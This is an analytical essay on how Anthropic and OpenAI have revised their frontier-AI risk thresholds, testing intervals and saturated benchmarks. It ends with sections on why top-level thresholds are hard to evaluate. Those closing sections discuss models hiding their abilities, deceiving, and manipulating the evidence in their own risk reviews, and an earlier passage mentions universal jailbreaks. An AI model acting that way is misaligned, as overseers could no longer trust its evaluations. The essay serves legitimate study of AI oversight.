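The change may have affected how Anthropic classified Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic placed the model below the new threshold, despite finding that it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether the model would have crossed the February threshold seems to depend mostly on whether the weapons it could help with would have been much worse than COVID-19.

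In October 2024, Anthropic had also stopped using one of its thresholds to trigger stronger safeguards. Its first policy required them for a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger. It decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3 protections, and kept the threshold only as a signal to test a model further.

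OpenAI's first framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 the company removed Low and Medium, saying they played no operational part in its preparedness work. This was reasonable for a company deciding when to add safeguards, since under the new framework these begin at High, but it gave outsiders less warning. When a model makes progress that would once have moved it from Low to Medium, it now stays below High, and outsiders can tell only from its test scores that it is getting closer. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's legal-compliance document again defined a tier below High.

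### Moved goalposts or corrected guesses?

thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe the crossing shouldn't count, because they make commitments in advance precisely so that they won't have to rely on their judgement in the rush before a release. He doesn't object to every relaxation, since a company that could never loosen a rule could never afford to write a strict one. But he wants much stronger reasons for a change when a model is about to cross.

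He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good release decisions so far. So he mainly questions how useful a written threshold is if everyone ends up relying on the company's judgement anyway.

The reply is that the early thresholds were poor guesses, and following them wastes effort or misses the real danger. Anthropic, for example, chose its replication threshold before it understood the threat well. Williams and Freund approve of Anthropic's continuing revisions to its policy. They don't expect current frameworks to remain adequate, and they warn the industry against settling on one approach too early.

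The timing of a revision alone can't show whether a company changed a threshold to avoid it. An honest company would also revise a threshold when a model came close, because that is when its staff first have to apply the wording to a real case.

The direction of the changes is somewhat more informative. Three changes clearly made a threshold harder to cross: Anthropic demoted replication in 2024 and reworded the research threshold in February and July 2026. The other two changes, in April and May 2026, had mixed effects. This is only weak evidence, because if honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, all three clear changes would make crossing harder one time in eight. A cautious company would also set its first thresholds too low and later raise them. Anthropic has also added thresholds over the same period, including those for AI research and sabotage.

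Reporting each model's result under both the old and the new wording would provide better evidence. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos 5, readers would know whether the May revision changed the outcome. Dated drafts would also help by showing whether the company started rewriting a threshold before or after it saw the test results. Outsiders can't get these drafts, but METR's evaluators might be able to, since they now have access like that of Anthropic's employees.

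Whether the safeguards stay in place also matters, because a company that corrects a bad threshold but keeps them gains little from the change. Anthropic did something like this when it published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 without being required to.

A change to the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 looks less favourable. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people the standard had to stop, in the same month that it first put ASL-3 protections into use. It reasoned that the weapons danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't seem to depend on anything new, so Anthropic could have made it long before the standard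 came into use.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, which is evidence against the strongest version of the charge. The company had made that threshold harder to meet only four months earlier, and it could have tried to do so again. But meeting the threshold had fairly mild consequences, so the declaration doesn't show what Anthropic would do if meeting a threshold required it to stop. A company could make its revisions more credible by applying each new wording only to models it starts training after the change.

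### How long a classification lasts

A classification can go out of date because people find better ways to use the same model, or because the developer builds a more capable one. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer to allow for this. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still at least a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute.

To set such a buffer, Anthropic had to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. It later admitted that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't make confident predictions. It relied on rough predictions instead, and thought this posed little risk as long as abilities improved smoothly. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and required only informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities.

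The same revision called for a full assessment after a 4-fold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Anthropic found that the previous interval of three months led staff to prioritize the frequency of testing over its quality. One round finished three days late, and some tests left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason before answering.

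How long these margins last depends on the rate of progress:

| Yearly scale-up | Time to a 4-fold increase | Time to a 6-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

At the ordinary rate in Anthropic's example, the six-month limit is reached first. If the rate doubles, the 4-fold limit is reached first, and a company must retest about every four months. The old buffer would also run out in less than six months. A company that crosses the research threshold therefore needs to test about twice as often to keep the same margin, while its tests are becoming less reliable.

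Models' time horizons give another estimate of how quickly an assessment ages. METR calculated in January 2026 that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute were about four months. If the trend continues, the growth since an assessment is

growth factor = 2^(age of assessment ÷ doubling time).

With a doubling time of four months, six months of growth gives 2^(6 ÷ 4) = 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

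| Age of assessment | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times |

If the best model could complete eight-hour tasks when the company assessed it, the best model six months later could complete tasks of about 23 or 33 hours, but it wouldn't necessarily be three or four times as dangerous. A small increase might take a model past the last obstacle to an attack, while a large one might make no difference if the remaining obstacles are physical. These growth factors also describe the frontier as a whole. A particular model's capability rises more slowly because only its tools and the skill of its users improve.

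Imprecision in the original measurement may cause more error than the measurement's age. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours, even when METR counted cheating as failure. The upper bound is eight times the lower, a difference as large as a year of growth at the slower rate.

Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has let each risk report describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August used the full 30 days, covering models as of 15 July. thezvi remarks that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. If the next report came six months later, the longest gap the policy allows, readers would by then be relying on seven-month-old evidence, and the frontier would have advanced by a factor of 3.4 or 5.3.

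Updates between reports reduce this problem. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. But the 30 days begin with the company's own determination, which could come some time after staff start using the model. Such a delay matters more as companies keep their best models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

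Outside reviews take even longer. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, more than ten weeks after the report appeared. It also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

### When the tests run out

Tests also become less useful as models reach the maximum scores. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer distinguish a model close to the threshold from one far beyond it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers. The employees know the work well, but the sample is small and their employer has an interest in the answer.

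Anthropic's August report still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, found the company noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had reached their limit.

Anthropic built a replacement called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. To leave room for improvement, Anthropic removed the tasks that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do reliably. thezvi reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the internal Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

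Removing those tasks keeps the test useful for longer, but it takes away successes from Mythos Preview in particular, so Model 2's lead over it may look larger than it is. If Anthropic later removes the tasks that Model 2 can do, the scores will fall again and the 85% mark will need a new justification. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the threshold still marked the same level of capability, because Anthropic would be changing both the test and the cut-off.

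### Why the top levels are the hardest

Developers can check a test more easily if they have an example of what it should detect. When OpenAI wrote its Critical level for cyberattack, no model had shown the ability it described. Now that OpenAI has placed Astra in that level, it can see which of its earlier tests gave warning and adjust them. Developers can't wait for a first example of permanent loss of control before correcting their tests for it.

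Examples from weaker models can only partly substitute for examples from stronger ones. A model told to perform badly may leave different traces from one that hides its abilities without being told to, and the second might also be better at hiding them. A test could therefore catch every deceptive weak model and still miss the strong one that the top level describes.

A highly capable model may also help produce the evidence about itself. At its research threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, including by AI systems. People couldn't read that many records. But Anthropic warns that by then AI may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and may be very good at deception and obscuring evidence. It wants analysts to consider carefully whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

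Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and a safe model would get a clean report 95% of the time. If an independent review would give a dangerous model a clean report half the time, a clean report lowers the chance of danger to about 5.5%. If a dangerous model can influence the review enough to get a clean report 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10%, so the report provides no evidence of safety even though it could look exactly the same as the independent one.

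A company can reduce this problem by keeping some evidence out of the model's reach, for example by having people or an older model check a sample of the records. An older model is less likely to share the new one's aims if the company trained it separately, but it may miss things the new model can hide. People can check the older model's work only on the small part of the records they have time to read.
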